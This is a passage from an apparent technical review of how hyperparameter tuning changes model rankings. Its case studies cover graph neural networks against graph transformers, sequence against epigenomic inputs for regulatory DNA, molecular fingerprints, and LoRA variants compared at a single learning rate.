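| PascalVOC-SP (F1) | 0.1268 → 0.2078 | 0.1265 → 0.2718 | 0.2873 → 0.3880 | 0.3748 → 0.4440 |
| COCO-SP (F1) | 0.0841 → 0.1338 | 0.1339 → 0.2125 | 0.2641 → 0.2922 | 0.3412 → 0.3884 |

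The ranking reversed on both peptide datasets. On Peptides-func, tuning improved GCN by 0.093 and did not improve GPS, so GPS's published lead of about 0.06 became a deficit of about 0.03, as the tunability identity predicts. On Peptides-struct, the final gap is only 0.005, but the standard deviation between seeds is at most 0.0014 for either model.

GPS also improved with retuning on the image datasets and stayed ahead of GatedGCN. Its lead shrank from 0.088 to 0.056 on PascalVOC-SP and grew from 0.077 to 0.096 on COCO-SP. On PascalVOC-SP, the retuned GatedGCN scored 0.388, above the published 0.375 for GPS, so if only GatedGCN had been retuned, it would have wrongly appeared better than the transformer.

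A wider sweep would probably have improved performance. Wherever Tönshoff and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the best value was 0.001, the highest they allowed. All three message-passing networks used the deepest available head on the peptide datasets and the largest number of layers on PascalVOC-SP. GPS used a middle value for both settings on those datasets, so wider ranges might have helped the message-passing networks more than GPS.

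The gains also reflect changes outside the sweep. Tönshoff and colleagues trained every model with the learning-rate schedule that GPS already used, and switched to larger batches and a different activation function. They also fixed GCN's skip connections, which are meant to carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. In the older code, the input still passed through the layer's final non-linear step, which may have weakened the training signal.

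### Why a linear head held back the graph networks

To make one prediction for a whole molecule, a network combines the node lists into a single list, usually by averaging. A prediction head then turns that list into the output. The published peptide baselines used a linear head, which only multiplies by weights w and adds up. With n nodes, and leaving out the constant term, the output is

w · (h₁ + … + h_n)/n = (w·h₁ + … + w·h_n)/n

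The right side is an average of contributions, one per node. In a message-passing network, each contribution depends only on atoms within L edges of its node, so distant parts of the molecule cannot interact.

In an invented task, molecules contain two types of atom and the target is p², where p is the share of the first type. Averaging over the atoms can give p exactly, but a linear head can only return a + bp. If it is correct at p = 0 and p = 1, it returns 0.5 at p = 0.5, where the target is 0.25. Neighbouring atoms give a node only partial information about p, because p depends on the whole molecule. A two-layer head can fit the target because it can represent a curve.

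GPS doesn't need the deeper head, because attention can deliver p to every node and the feed-forward network inside the layer can compute p². A linear head then only has to pass on the average.

To test this explanation, Tönshoff and colleagues replaced only the linear head in the original configurations with a two-layer one. On Peptides-struct, that change accounted for almost the whole gap between the message-passing networks and the transformers. On Peptides-func, it produced a large part of the improvement. GPS scored about the same with either head.

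### Hyperparameter or architecture?

One could object that a GCN with a deeper head is a new architecture, so the 2023 study replaced the old baseline rather than tuning it. Unlike the learning rate, head depth changes which functions a network can represent.

Whether head depth should be tuned depends on the claim under test. Dwivedi and colleagues wanted to know whether passing messages between neighbours limits a network on long-range tasks. The head comes after all the message passing, and both families can use the same one, so head depth is a setting to tune, and a linear head for every model is a shared default that happens to suit transformers. If the claim were only that GCN with a linear head does badly on the peptide tasks, the published result would stand.

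Positional encodings raise the same issue, since papers often present them as part of a graph transformer. De Schouwer and colleagues proved that the ability of GPS-type models to tell certain graphs apart comes from these encodings, and that a sufficiently expressive message-passing network with the same encodings could match that ability. Tönshoff and colleagues were therefore right to make the encodings available for every model. All three message-passing networks used them on both peptide datasets.

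### Normalisation and the corrected metric

Two other corrections in the 2023 study had little to do with tuning. The image datasets describe each region with features on very different scales, such as colour values and pixel coordinates. The original experiments used the raw values. For every model, Tönshoff and colleagues subtracted each feature's training mean and divided by its standard deviation.

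They then trained the old configurations on PascalVOC-SP with normalised features and no other change. For GCN, GINE and GPS, normalisation alone produced at least half of the total gain. GPS gained 0.069 in all, so tuning and the other changes added at most about 0.035. For GatedGCN, normalisation raised the score only slightly but made it much more stable across seeds. Normalisation also explains most of an earlier gap between GPS and CRaWl, a method based on random walks and the only one with published scores on normalised features. CRaWl's lead fell from 0.084 to 0.015.

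The other correction concerned PCQM-Contact. For each true contact, the model ranks all candidate partners for an atom, and the score is the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank). Dwivedi and colleagues had specified a filtered version, which removes an atom's other true partners before ranking each one, but their code did not remove them.

Suppose a model ranks the atom itself first, followed by its two true partners. The raw score is (1/2 + 1/3)/2 = 0.42. Filtering puts each true partner second, which raises the score to 0.5. If the evaluator also removes the atom itself, which can never be a correct answer, the same predictions score 1.

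| Mean reciprocal rank after retuning | GCN | GINE | GatedGCN | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.3424 | 0.3509 | 0.3495 | 0.3498 |
| Filtered | 0.3631 | 0.3725 | 0.3714 | 0.3722 |
| Filtered, without the atom itself | 0.4526 | 0.4617 | 0.4670 | 0.4703 |

GINE is narrowly ahead in the first two rows and GPS in the third. Retuning raised the raw scores by around 0.03, while the choice of filter changes the scores by up to 0.12. A paper that compared its own filtered scores with older raw ones would report progress that came entirely from the scoring code.

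### Do the tasks need distant information?

The retuned scores left open whether message-passing networks handle distant information better than expected or whether the peptide tasks don't require it. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, measured how far trained models reach, using the hyperparameters from the 2023 sweep. Their range for a node u is an average distance, weighted by influence:

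range(u) = Σ_v |∂F_u/∂x_v| d(u, v) / Σ_v |∂F_u/∂x_v|

Here d(u, v) is the number of edges between u and v, and the derivative measures how much the output at u changes when the input at v changes. If half the influence comes from u itself and half from a node four edges away, the range is 2.

On PascalVOC-SP, the message-passing networks had a range of two to three edges, and GPS had a range of about ten. Models with a longer range scored better. On the peptide tasks, the range of the message-passing networks stayed at about one edge, while GPS and a pure transformer had longer ranges and scored worst. Bamberger and colleagues concluded that PascalVOC-SP is to some degree a long-range task and that the peptide tasks are probably local.

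They compared only six models, which also differed in other ways, so the correlation is only suggestive. On the peptide tasks, they measured the range before the averaging step and the head. A target that depends on the whole molecule, as p² does, can therefore still appear local by this measure if a simple average carries the global information.

*Molecular Fingerprints Are Strong Models for Peptide Function Prediction* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a model that uses no message passing. Its classifier used only substructures within two bonds of each atom, yet it beat the best long-range graph network on Peptides-func by 1.5% in the area under the precision-recall curve.

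### Twenty-one Bayesian searches on toxicity data

*Comparison of Optimised Geometric Deep Learning Architectures* (Kalian, Otte and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the full protocol of separate Bayesian searches with cross-validation. It compares how well three message-passing networks predict whether a molecule activates a given laboratory toxicity assay: GCN; the graph attention network (GAT), which learns attention weights only for direct neighbours; and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a close relative of GINE.

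The seven datasets contained 241, 306, 553, 560, 1,012, 1,013 and 3,703 molecules. Each of the three networks had a separate search on each dataset, for a total of 21 searches. Each search evaluated 100 settings by 5-fold cross-validation, which took about 10,500 training runs in all. GCN had seven hyperparameters, and GAT and GIN had eight each. All the models had at least three fully connected layers after the averaging step, so none was limited by a linear head.

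With the best settings, the mean AUC across the folds ranged from 0.728 to 0.849. GIN scored highest on the five largest datasets and GAT on the two smallest, while GCN was weakest on average. Kalian and colleagues concluded that GIN suits large datasets and GAT suits small ones.

The evidence for this is weak. On the five larger datasets the networks scored within two points of each other, and on three of them within one point. GAT's lead on the two smallest was clearer, but those scores were also the noisiest. With 241 molecules, each fold tests on about 48, which gives an AUC of 0.8 a standard error of roughly 0.065. Kalian and colleagues acknowledged that the standard deviations across folds overlapped. They gave weight to the consistency of the pattern, but two of the five datasets where GIN did best come from the same liver cell line and are almost identical in size, so they may not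 be independent evidence.

The study had no separate test data, so the reported scores are also the ones the search maximised. Kalian and colleagues argued that this matters less for comparing networks than for deploying one. That is true if selection inflates all three scores equally, but nobody checked whether it does.

GCN's last place may be partly due to its search space. In all seven of its searches, learning rate and score had a correlation above 0.5. The range ended at 0.001, so better learning rates may lie above it.

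The best settings varied widely, even for one network across datasets. Kalian and colleagues measured the distance between the best settings of different networks as a fraction of the largest distance between any two settings tried. GCN and GAT were closer to each other than either was to GIN. Much of this difference is an artefact of entering a zero for any hyperparameter that a network lacks. They estimated that these zeros alone could put GIN at 55% of the maximum possible distance from GCN and 63% from GAT, compared with 32% between GCN and GAT.

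The variety suggests that one shared setting would have been far from the best found for many of the 21 pairings. But a distant setting can score almost as well, so we cannot infer how much accuracy would have been lost. Kalian and colleagues reported no scores at default settings, so we also cannot tell from their study whether tuning changed the ranking.

### Later re-evaluations

In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) tuned GCN, GAT and a third classic network, GraphSAGE, on 18 datasets where the task is to label individual nodes, such as sorting papers in a citation network by topic. They also retrained seven graph transformers, tuning the shared hyperparameters over the same ranges and the rest over the ranges in each transformer's paper. A classic network came first on 17 of the 18 datasets.

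Several of those wins are effectively ties. On ogbn-products, a network of products that customers buy together, GraphSAGE scored 83.89% and the best transformer 83.82%, with standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.11. Other wins are large, such as GAT's lead of about five points on the protein network ogbn-proteins.

The biggest change was on Roman-Empire, a graph of the words in a Wikipedia article. GCN's score rose from 73.7% to 91.3%, but without residual (skip) connections the tuned GCN reached only 74.8%. Roman-Empire was also the only dataset where a transformer stayed ahead, with 92.7%.

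The following year, Luo, Shi and Wu (2025) returned to the long-range benchmark in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, a study of 14 datasets. They allowed up to 20 layers and made six components optional, including edge features, residual connections and feed-forward blocks. The table compares their best message-passing network with the 2023 results.

| Dataset | Best message-passing network, 2023 | Best message-passing network, 2025 | GPS, 2023 |
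|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func | 0.6860 | 0.7261 | 0.6534 |
| Peptides-struct (error) | 0.2460 | 0.2421 | 0.2509 |
| PascalVOC-SP | 0.3880 | 0.4263 | 0.4440 |
| COCO-SP | 0.2922 | 0.3802 | 0.3884 |

The 2023 sweep had underestimated these networks. GPS still leads on the image datasets, but by 0.018 and 0.008 instead of 0.056 and 0.096. Luo and colleagues also retrained the transformers in the same search space, found no improvement on the published scores, and used the published ones.

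Tuning is harder to distinguish from redesign here than with head depth. The GCN that scored 0.7261 on Peptides-func used neither residual connections nor feed-forward blocks, and it still reached 0.7191 without edge features, so it is close to the original network. On PascalVOC-SP, removing any one of these three components lowered GCN's score by between 0.04 and 0.06. With all three, a message-passing layer resembles a GPS layer without attention. Comparing the two then shows little about GCN as originally described, but it is a better test of whether attention helps.

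As of late 2026, neither family was consistently better. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. Among datasets with enough papers to compare, message-passing networks held the best score on 47.2% and graph transformers on 39.1%, and these shares changed little over two years. Message-passing networks led on node-level tasks, while transformers were slightly ahead on graph-level tasks.

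Weak baselines remained common. Ritzert, who also worked on the 2023 re-evaluation, found that 67.1% of the papers gave at least one method a significantly worse score than another paper had already published for it. In 38.5% of cases, using the method's best published score would have closed at least half the gap to the top result on that dataset. Some of these differences may reflect different test conditions, because the extraction can mix incompatible results. Ritzert also counted any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation. The rate was lower for the Open Graph Benchmark, which has long kept a public leaderboard of the best scores.

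## DNA sequence against epigenomic measurements as input

The earlier cases compared models and loss functions on the same data, but researchers also compare types of input data. In *Boosting tissue-specific prediction of active cis-regulatory regions through deep learning*, Cappelletti, Petrini and colleagues (2022) predicted which regulatory regions of human DNA are active. One network used the DNA sequence as input and the other used epigenomic measurements. Tuning improved both networks, but the published results do not establish whether tuning changed which one was better.

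*Hyper-Dimensional Fingerprints as Molecular Representations* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence about rankings. It compares three ways of describing a molecule before and after tuning, and the best one changed in at least two of 16 comparisons.

### Regulatory regions and the two inputs

About 98% of human DNA does not code for proteins, but some of this DNA controls when genes are switched on. A promoter lies at the start of a gene, where the cell begins copying the gene into RNA. An enhancer increases that copying, often from some distance away. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same DNA, but a region may be active in one cell type and inactive in another.

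Cappelletti and colleagues took their labels from FANTOM5, a database of where cells start copying DNA into RNA and how often. They counted an enhancer as active if the database showed any copying there, and a promoter as active if the amount of copying passed a threshold. They trained separate networks for each of four lines of laboratory-grown human cells.

Epigenomic measurements record which proteins are attached to a region of DNA in a particular cell line, what chemical marks the region's packaging carries and how accessible it is. A feed-forward network (FFNN) received these as a plain list of numbers. In such a network, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer.

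The other input was the DNA sequence, 200 letters per region, with each letter coded as a row of zeros with a single 1. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along the sequence, so it can recognise a short pattern, such as a protein's binding site, wherever it occurs. The letters came from a standard reference genome, so they were the same for all four cell lines. The CNN had to learn which sequences tend to be active in a given line, whereas the FFNN received measurements from that line.

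The two inputs partly overlapped. On hg19, the older version of the reference genome, the FFNN's features also included a marker for stretches rich in the letter pair CG and a score for how little each region has changed during evolution. The marker depends on the sequence, and neither feature describes the state of a particular cell.

### Fixed and tuned networks

Each network had a fixed version and a tuned version. Cappelletti and colleagues took the fixed FFNN's layers and optimiser from an earlier study of the same data and set its learning rate by brief manual tuning. The fixed CNN had its own settings, so the comparison did not strictly use shared defaults, though two such different networks could sensibly share few settings.

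The table gives the main settings on hg19.

| Setting | FFNN, fixed | FFNN, tuned | CNN, fixed | CNN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.002 | always 0.002 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 to 256 | 256 | always 256 |
| Maximum passes through the data | 64 | 32 to 1,000 | 100 | always 100 |
| Units in fully connected layers | 16, 4 and 2 | up to 256, 128 and 64 | 10 and 10 | 10, 32 or 64 in each |
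| Filters per convolutional layer | – | – | 64 or 128 | 32, 64 or 128 |
| Dropout rate | none | none | 0.5 | always 0.1 |

The search for the FFNN covered both the network's structure and its training settings. The search for the CNN covered only structure, so it could not have found a better learning rate if one existed.

The FFNN's search space included the fixed FFNN, but the CNN's did not include the fixed CNN. Every tuned CNN had a lower dropout rate than the fixed one and an extra step that normalises the signals between layers, so some of the CNN's improvement may come from these changes rather than from the search.

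The FFNN's search often selected the largest layers allowed, so Cappelletti and colleagues allowed bigger networks when they moved to the newer reference genome, hg38. The search also tended to select learning rates near the bottom of the range, but they left that range unchanged.

They tuned with two Python packages, Ray and HyperOpt, but do not state the predictive model or the number of trials. HyperOpt's usual method is TPE, so the searches probably did not use a Gaussian process. An earlier version of the study, *Bayesian optimization improves tissue-specific prediction of active regulatory regions* (Cappelletti, Petrini and colleagues, 2020), used scikit-optimize instead.

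### Scoring with few active regions

Inactive regions greatly outnumber active ones, with an average of 22 inactive enhancers for every active one on hg19. The tuner therefore maximised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of regions predicted to be active that are active, and recall is the share of active regions that the network finds. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of active regions, about 0.04 for these enhancers.

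For the final scores, Cappelletti and colleagues split the data at random ten times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Within each training set they made further 80/20 splits for tuning, and on hg19 they scored each trial by its mean over ten of these. The test regions did not influence the choice of settings, so selection bias from tuning should not have inflated the test scores.

The earlier study of these data had removed many inactive regions from its test set, which raises precision even if the network is no better. If a network finds 80% of active enhancers and wrongly flags 2% of inactive ones, its precision is 0.80/(0.80 + 22 × 0.02), or 65%, when there are 22 inactive enhancers per active one. With two per active one, it is 95%. When Cappelletti and colleagues rebalanced both the training and test sets by removing inactive regions, the average AUPRC of the two tuned networks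 for separating active from inactive enhancers rose from 0.81 to 0.89. Rebalancing only the training set lowered it to 0.66, probably because it discarded much of the training data. Their main comparisons used the original proportions.

### Did tuning change the winner?

On hg19, tuning significantly raised the AUPRC of both networks in all five tasks, at the 0.01 level of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences are consistently in one direction. In the 2020 version, Cappelletti and colleagues reported that the tuned FFNN beat the fixed one in all 200 paired comparisons (five tasks, four cell lines and ten splits). These comparisons are not independent, because each training set was a random 70% of the regions and any two of these sets share about 70% of their regions, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance.

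It is unknown whether the ranking of the two inputs reversed. Cappelletti and colleagues did not test the fixed FFNN against the fixed CNN, and they show the fixed scores only in bar charts, averaged over the cell lines. They also do not give the size of each network's gain in the text, so the tunability identity cannot be used to calculate how much the fixed settings distorted the gap.

They did test the tuned networks against each other on hg19:

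| Task | Better AUPRC | Better AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive enhancers or inactive promoters | CNN | CNN |
| Active or inactive promoters | FFNN | no significant difference |
| Active or inactive enhancers | FFNN | FFNN |
| Active enhancers or active promoters | no significant difference | FFNN |
| Active regulatory regions or everything else | no significant difference | no significant difference |

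AUROC is the measure called AUC in earlier sections. On each measure, the CNN wins one task and the FFNN wins two, but the winner differs between the measures for two of the tasks.

The result for active enhancers against active promoters also changed between versions of the study. In 2020, Cappelletti and colleagues found the tuned CNN better at separating enhancers from promoters, whether both were active or both inactive, and suggested that it had picked up sequence patterns typical of each. In 2022, it was better only for the inactive regions. The data were the same, but the tuning package, the proportions of the splits and the CNN's batch size had changed. Cappelletti and colleagues reported no significance test for this comparison in 2020, so the CNN's lead may have been small.

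Another comparison did compare a tuned model with an untuned one. The tuned CNN significantly outperformed DeepEnhancer, an earlier CNN for finding enhancers, on all three tasks that involve enhancers. DeepEnhancer ran with its published hyperparameters, although it was designed for sequences of 300 letters and a somewhat different task. The result shows that the tuned CNN was a strong model for these data, but DeepEnhancer might have matched it if it had been tuned too.

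### A larger gap on the newer genome version

On hg38, the tuned FFNN's AUPRC was about double the tuned CNN's in the tasks that separate active from inactive regions. Cappelletti and colleagues considered this unsurprising, since epigenomic measurements are known to be more informative about activity than the sequence is. This plausibly explains why the FFNN did better, but not why the gap was so much smaller on hg19.

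The datasets differed in much more than the reference genome. Across the three cell lines in both datasets, the number of active enhancers rose from 5,237 to 24,290. Weakly active promoters, which the hg19 data had left out, now counted as inactive. Some kinds of measurement were no longer available and were replaced by others, and both searches covered wider spaces. Any of these changes could have widened the gap, so the wider search can't be singled out as the cause.

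The labels probably mattered a good deal. Of the regions active in at least one of the two datasets, 12% were labelled inactive in the other. Active and inactive enhancers also became harder to separate overall, even though the classes were less unbalanced.

### Separating the input from the architecture

A more basic problem affects both genome versions. The input and the architecture always changed together, so no amount of tuning can reveal which of them caused a difference. If S(input, network) is the tuned score of a combination, the measured gap is

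S(epigenomic, FFNN) − S(sequence, CNN) = [S(epigenomic, FFNN) − S(sequence, FFNN)] + [S(sequence, FFNN) − S(sequence, CNN)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the input while keeping the FFNN, and the second is the effect of changing the network while keeping sequence as the input. Both contain the score of an FFNN trained on sequence, which the study did not measure.

Some invented scores show how misleading the gap can be:

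| Input | FFNN | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Epigenomic measurements | 0.80 | 0.75 |

A researcher who ran only the FFNN on measurements and the CNN on sequence would see a gap of 0.10. But the advantage of measurements over sequence is 0.30 with an FFNN and 0.05 with a CNN, so the effect of the input in this example depends on the network.

A crossed design would test both models on both types of input, with a separate hyperparameter search for each of the four combinations. The FFNN can easily take sequence as input, since 200 letters encoded as four numbers each make a list of 800 numbers. But it would probably do badly, because it would have to learn the same pattern separately at every position.

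Running the CNN on the measurements requires changing the data, because Cappelletti and colleagues averaged each measurement over the whole region, and a list of averages has no meaningful order for a filter to slide along. A researcher could instead record each measurement at every position and place these values alongside the DNA letters. The same CNN could then read the sequence, the measurements or both. If it did better with both than with the measurements alone, the sequence must contain useful information that the measurements lack. Cappelletti and colleagues proposed combining the inputs in later work, using a network with a branch for each.

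A network that reads only DNA sequence and predicts activity far better than chance is enough to support the claim that sequence carries useful information about activity. A crossed design matters only for the stronger claim that one input is more informative than the other.

### Slower convergence of the CNN search

Cappelletti and colleagues also noticed that the search usually converged quickly for the FFNN but more slowly for the CNN. In the hg38 searches, the distribution of validation scores had one peak for the FFNN and up to three for the CNN. They suggested that this difference might partly explain the CNN's slower convergence.

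A single choice, such as having no convolutional layers, could produce a cluster of poor scores, so several peaks in the scores need not mean several optima. But if a search uses many trials there, it has fewer left for improving the good settings.

An equal number of trials would then leave the CNN further below its best score than the FFNN is below its own, which would exaggerate the FFNN's lead. An extra shortfall of 0.05 in AUPRC could change which model scores higher on a task where the two are close, but poorer tuning could not explain a twofold difference unless the CNN's search had failed badly.

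The paper gives no trial counts, so we do not know whether the search budgets were equal. Plotting each network's best score so far against the number of trials would show whether the CNN was still improving when its search stopped. If it was, the researcher could continue that search until it seems to have converged, as Melis and colleagues did with each of their language-model searches.

### Molecular fingerprints before and after tuning

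Teufel and colleagues used a crossed design in their work on hyperdimensional fingerprints (HDF), a type of molecular fingerprint they proposed. A molecular fingerprint turns a molecule of any size into a list of numbers of fixed length. The widely used Morgan fingerprint records which small fragments surround each atom, but different fragments can share a position in the list, which loses information. HDF gives atomic properties random vectors and combines them along the molecule's bonds, without any training.

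The comparison covers HDF, Morgan and RDKit fingerprints (the last from a chemistry software library) with four kinds of model: gradient boosting, nearest neighbours, random forests and neural networks. Each model predicted four molecular properties, which gives 16 pairs of model and property. Each combination of fingerprint, model and property ran with default settings and again after the fingerprint and model were tuned together, using up to 30 configurations. The scores are averages over ten repetitions.

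HDF was the most accurate fingerprint in 15 of the 16 pairs with standard settings and in 13 after tuning, so at least two rankings reversed. Tuning improved all three fingerprints, but it improved Morgan and RDKit more than HDF. In the three pairs where HDF was not the most accurate after tuning, RDKit was better at predicting the HOMO-LUMO gap, an energy difference between two electron orbitals.

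The reversals occurred on a property for which the fingerprints already performed similarly. In a separate comparison using a neural network and standard settings, the average error on the HOMO-LUMO gap was 0.00729 for HDF and 0.00704 for RDKit, in atomic units of energy. For the internal energy of the same molecules, HDF's error was 0.52 and RDKit's was 9.17, a difference that tuning is unlikely to reverse.

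Every fingerprint ran with every model, so the choice of model cannot explain HDF's overall lead. The design also reduces unequal convergence. A neural network may need more than 30 trials, but this applies to all three fingerprints, so the shortfalls in trials should be more similar than those between a CNN and an FFNN. They may still differ somewhat because each fingerprint has its own settings.

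The smaller gain for HDF fits the pattern described earlier, in which developers arrive at a method's standard settings while working on it. Teufel and colleagues invented HDF, whereas the Morgan and RDKit fingerprints are older general-purpose tools. A comparison using only standard settings would have slightly overstated HDF's advantage but still identified the best fingerprint overall.

Fingerprint length can also favour one fingerprint over another. At lengths up to 256, HDF predicted more accurately than a Morgan fingerprint of the same length on the datasets tested. On BACE, a set of molecules tested against an enzyme, Morgan became slightly better at greater lengths. Fingerprints of the same length can also take different amounts of memory. Each Morgan entry is one bit, while each HDF number normally takes 32 bits, so a 2,048-entry Morgan fingerprint takes as much memory as a 64-number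 HDF vector.

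## Fine-tuning methods and training data compared at one learning rate

In most cases so far, the settings changed together with the code, the architecture or the scoring, so it is hard to say how much of a reversal came from the settings alone. Two recent studies of language models isolate a single hyperparameter. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows that the learning rate can determine which of two fine-tuning methods scores higher, even though the methods score about the same when each runs at its own best rate. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal between training datasets.

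Both groups tuned with grid search rather than Bayesian optimisation. The defaults here are learning rates that researchers carried over from earlier papers or public training code.

### How LoRA and PiSSA work

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on data for a particular task. Updating every weight of a large language model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with weight matrix W and input x, the output becomes

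h = Wx + γBAx

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is much smaller than m or n, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B, which hold (m + n)r numbers instead of the mn in W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero and A at random values, so training begins from the original model.

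Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants. Five of them change the starting values of A and B, three change the form of the addition, and one changes how the optimiser updates it. PiSSA belongs to the first group. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes W as a sum of simple matrices ordered by size, to build A and B from the r largest pieces. The smaller pieces stay frozen:

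h = (W − B₀A₀)x + BAx

B₀ and A₀ are the starting values of B and A. The model still begins with its original outputs, but A and B start by holding the largest part of W.

### The audit of 64 papers

The papers that introduced these variants reported large gains. PiSSA improved accuracy on a set of school maths problems by around 10%, and DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, gained 37.2% on commonsense questions. LoFT later claimed a 40.0% gain over DoRA.

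Lee and colleagues checked how much tuning supported such claims in 64 papers that used plain LoRA as a baseline. They counted the learning rate as tuned if a paper ran the baseline at three or more values on a GPT-style text-generating model. By this test, 46 papers used a fixed learning rate and 18 tuned it. Only two tuned the batch size, and only one varied the learning rate, batch size and rank.

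The test is fairly strict, since the 46 include the paper on the variant LoRA-GA, which tried two learning rates, and papers that tuned only on smaller models of another type. However, many of the 18 reported only their best scores, so readers cannot tell whether the search range included the best value for each method.

### The reversal on Gemma-3-1B

Lee and colleagues put all ten methods into one codebase for their own comparison. One experiment fine-tuned the billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1B on 100,000 maths problems at rank 128. It tested plain LoRA and four variants at twelve learning rates and three batch sizes, with three runs of each combination, or 540 runs in all. The table shows some of the results for batch size 64, as average accuracy (%) on two maths tests.

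| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 0.00036 | 19.73 | 20.59 | +0.86 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| Best for each method | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |

A researcher who compared the two methods only at a learning rate of 0.00002 would report that PiSSA scores about 50% higher than LoRA. At 0.0011, LoRA would lead by more than four points. When each method uses its best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.22 points, which is effectively a tie because the standard deviation between runs is almost 0.8 for both methods.

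The tunability identity accounts for the whole difference. At a learning rate of 0.00002, tuning would raise LoRA by 11.34 points and PiSSA by 7.01, so the apparent gap is 0.22 − (7.01 − 11.34) = 4.55. At 0.00063, LoRA is at its best and tuning would raise PiSSA by 1.57 points, so the gap is 0.22 − 1.57 = −1.35. The gap at 0.00063 is only about twice its standard error, but the gap at 0.0011 is far too large to be noise.

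Batch size can also reverse the ranking if the learning rate stays fixed. At 0.0002, LoRA leads 20.00 to 19.09 with a batch of 16, but PiSSA leads 20.68 to 17.54 with a batch of 64. The best learning rate rises with batch size for both methods, so the fixed rate is further below LoRA's optimum at the larger batch. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026), which Lee and colleagues cite, argues that a bias in batch size could explain the reported advantages of PiSSA and MiLoRA, another variant with different starting values.

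However, tuning batch size cannot make up for a poor learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00002, PiSSA scored at most 16.1 across the three batch sizes. With the learning rate tuned, it reached about 20.6 at every batch size.

### Ten methods within a point

The same pattern appeared on Qwen3-0.6B, where Lee and colleagues tested all ten methods on the maths task. LoRA did best at a learning rate of 0.0002, scoring 49.60, and PiSSA did best at 0.00002, scoring 49.43. PiSSA trailed by almost six points at LoRA's best rate, scoring 43.84, while LoRA trailed by about one point at PiSSA's best rate, scoring 48.37. The best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other.

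The spread between methods was also small on other models, though these experiments covered only five methods. It was 0.43 points for Llama-2-7B on maths, 1.75 for the same model on programming and 1.81 for Llama-2-13B on maths. Lee and colleagues ran each Llama setting only once, so they could not measure how much these scores vary between runs.

They describe no separate validation set, so each peak is probably the best of about a dozen test scores. That would make every peak slightly too high, but it should affect the methods similarly because each had the same number of trials.

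Some settings were the same for every method, including the learning-rate schedule, the warm-up period and the absence of dropout. Most of these settings came from PiSSA's original experiments, whereas the original MiLoRA and DoRA experiments used a different schedule and a dropout rate of 0.05. If the shared settings favoured any method, it should have been PiSSA, but PiSSA did no better than the others.

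An independent survey, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after evaluating 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments on text generation, language understanding and image classification. Performance depended more on the learning rate than on any other hyperparameter, and properly configured LoRA matched or beat most of its variants.

### Differences that remain after tuning

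He and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat most but not all variants, and the results from Lee and colleagues are also consistent with some variants being better than plain LoRA after tuning. On Gemma's maths task, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points behind LoRA at ranks of 32 or less. It was only slightly behind at rank 64, and was ahead by 0.22 points at rank 128 and 0.33 at rank 256. DoRA did best at low ranks. At rank 8, it beat LoRA by 1.1 points on maths and 0.95 on programming.

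Lee and colleagues call these differences marginal, which is reasonable for the smallest of them. But when accuracy is only about 20%, a difference of 1.67 points is about 8% of the score. A developer limited to a low rank might reasonably prefer DoRA to PiSSA, but would need to check the advantage on their own task.

The best learning rate also depends on the rank. For plain LoRA, it was 5.6 times as high at rank 4 as at rank 256. A study that raises the rank but keeps the learning rate fixed may therefore underestimate the benefit of higher ranks. Lee and colleagues think this partly explains why several earlier papers found no steady improvement with rank.

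The clearest counter-example is LoRA-One, which Lee and colleagues did not test. It computes starting values for A and B from the gradient of the full weight matrix. According to them, the LoRA-One paper reported an improvement of about 2% over LoRA on a Llama model after a thorough sweep of learning rates. The audit lists the paper among the few that tuned both learning rate and batch size, so the usual explanation, an untuned baseline, does not apply. However, the paper did not compare ranks, and the gain is similar in size to the rank-dependent differences among the other variants.

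Besides accuracy, another reason to choose a variant is that some are designed to preserve more of the original model's knowledge. None of these comparisons measured that.

### Why PiSSA needs a lower learning rate

Lee and colleagues explain the different optima by the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½λθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes θ to

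(1 − ηλ)θ

On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, gradient descent with learning rate η = 1/λ reaches the minimum in one step. If η is more than 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. A model's loss has different curvatures in different directions, and the largest curvature limits the learning rate. This is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The best learning rate should therefore be roughly inversely proportional to this eigenvalue, so a method with ten times the curvature should need about a tenth of the learning rate.

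There is a plausible reason for the higher curvature in PiSSA. With γ = 1 and plain gradient descent, a formula from He and colleagues gives the change in the layer's combined weights after one small step, here in the notation used above:

change ≈ −η(BBᵀG + GAᵀA)

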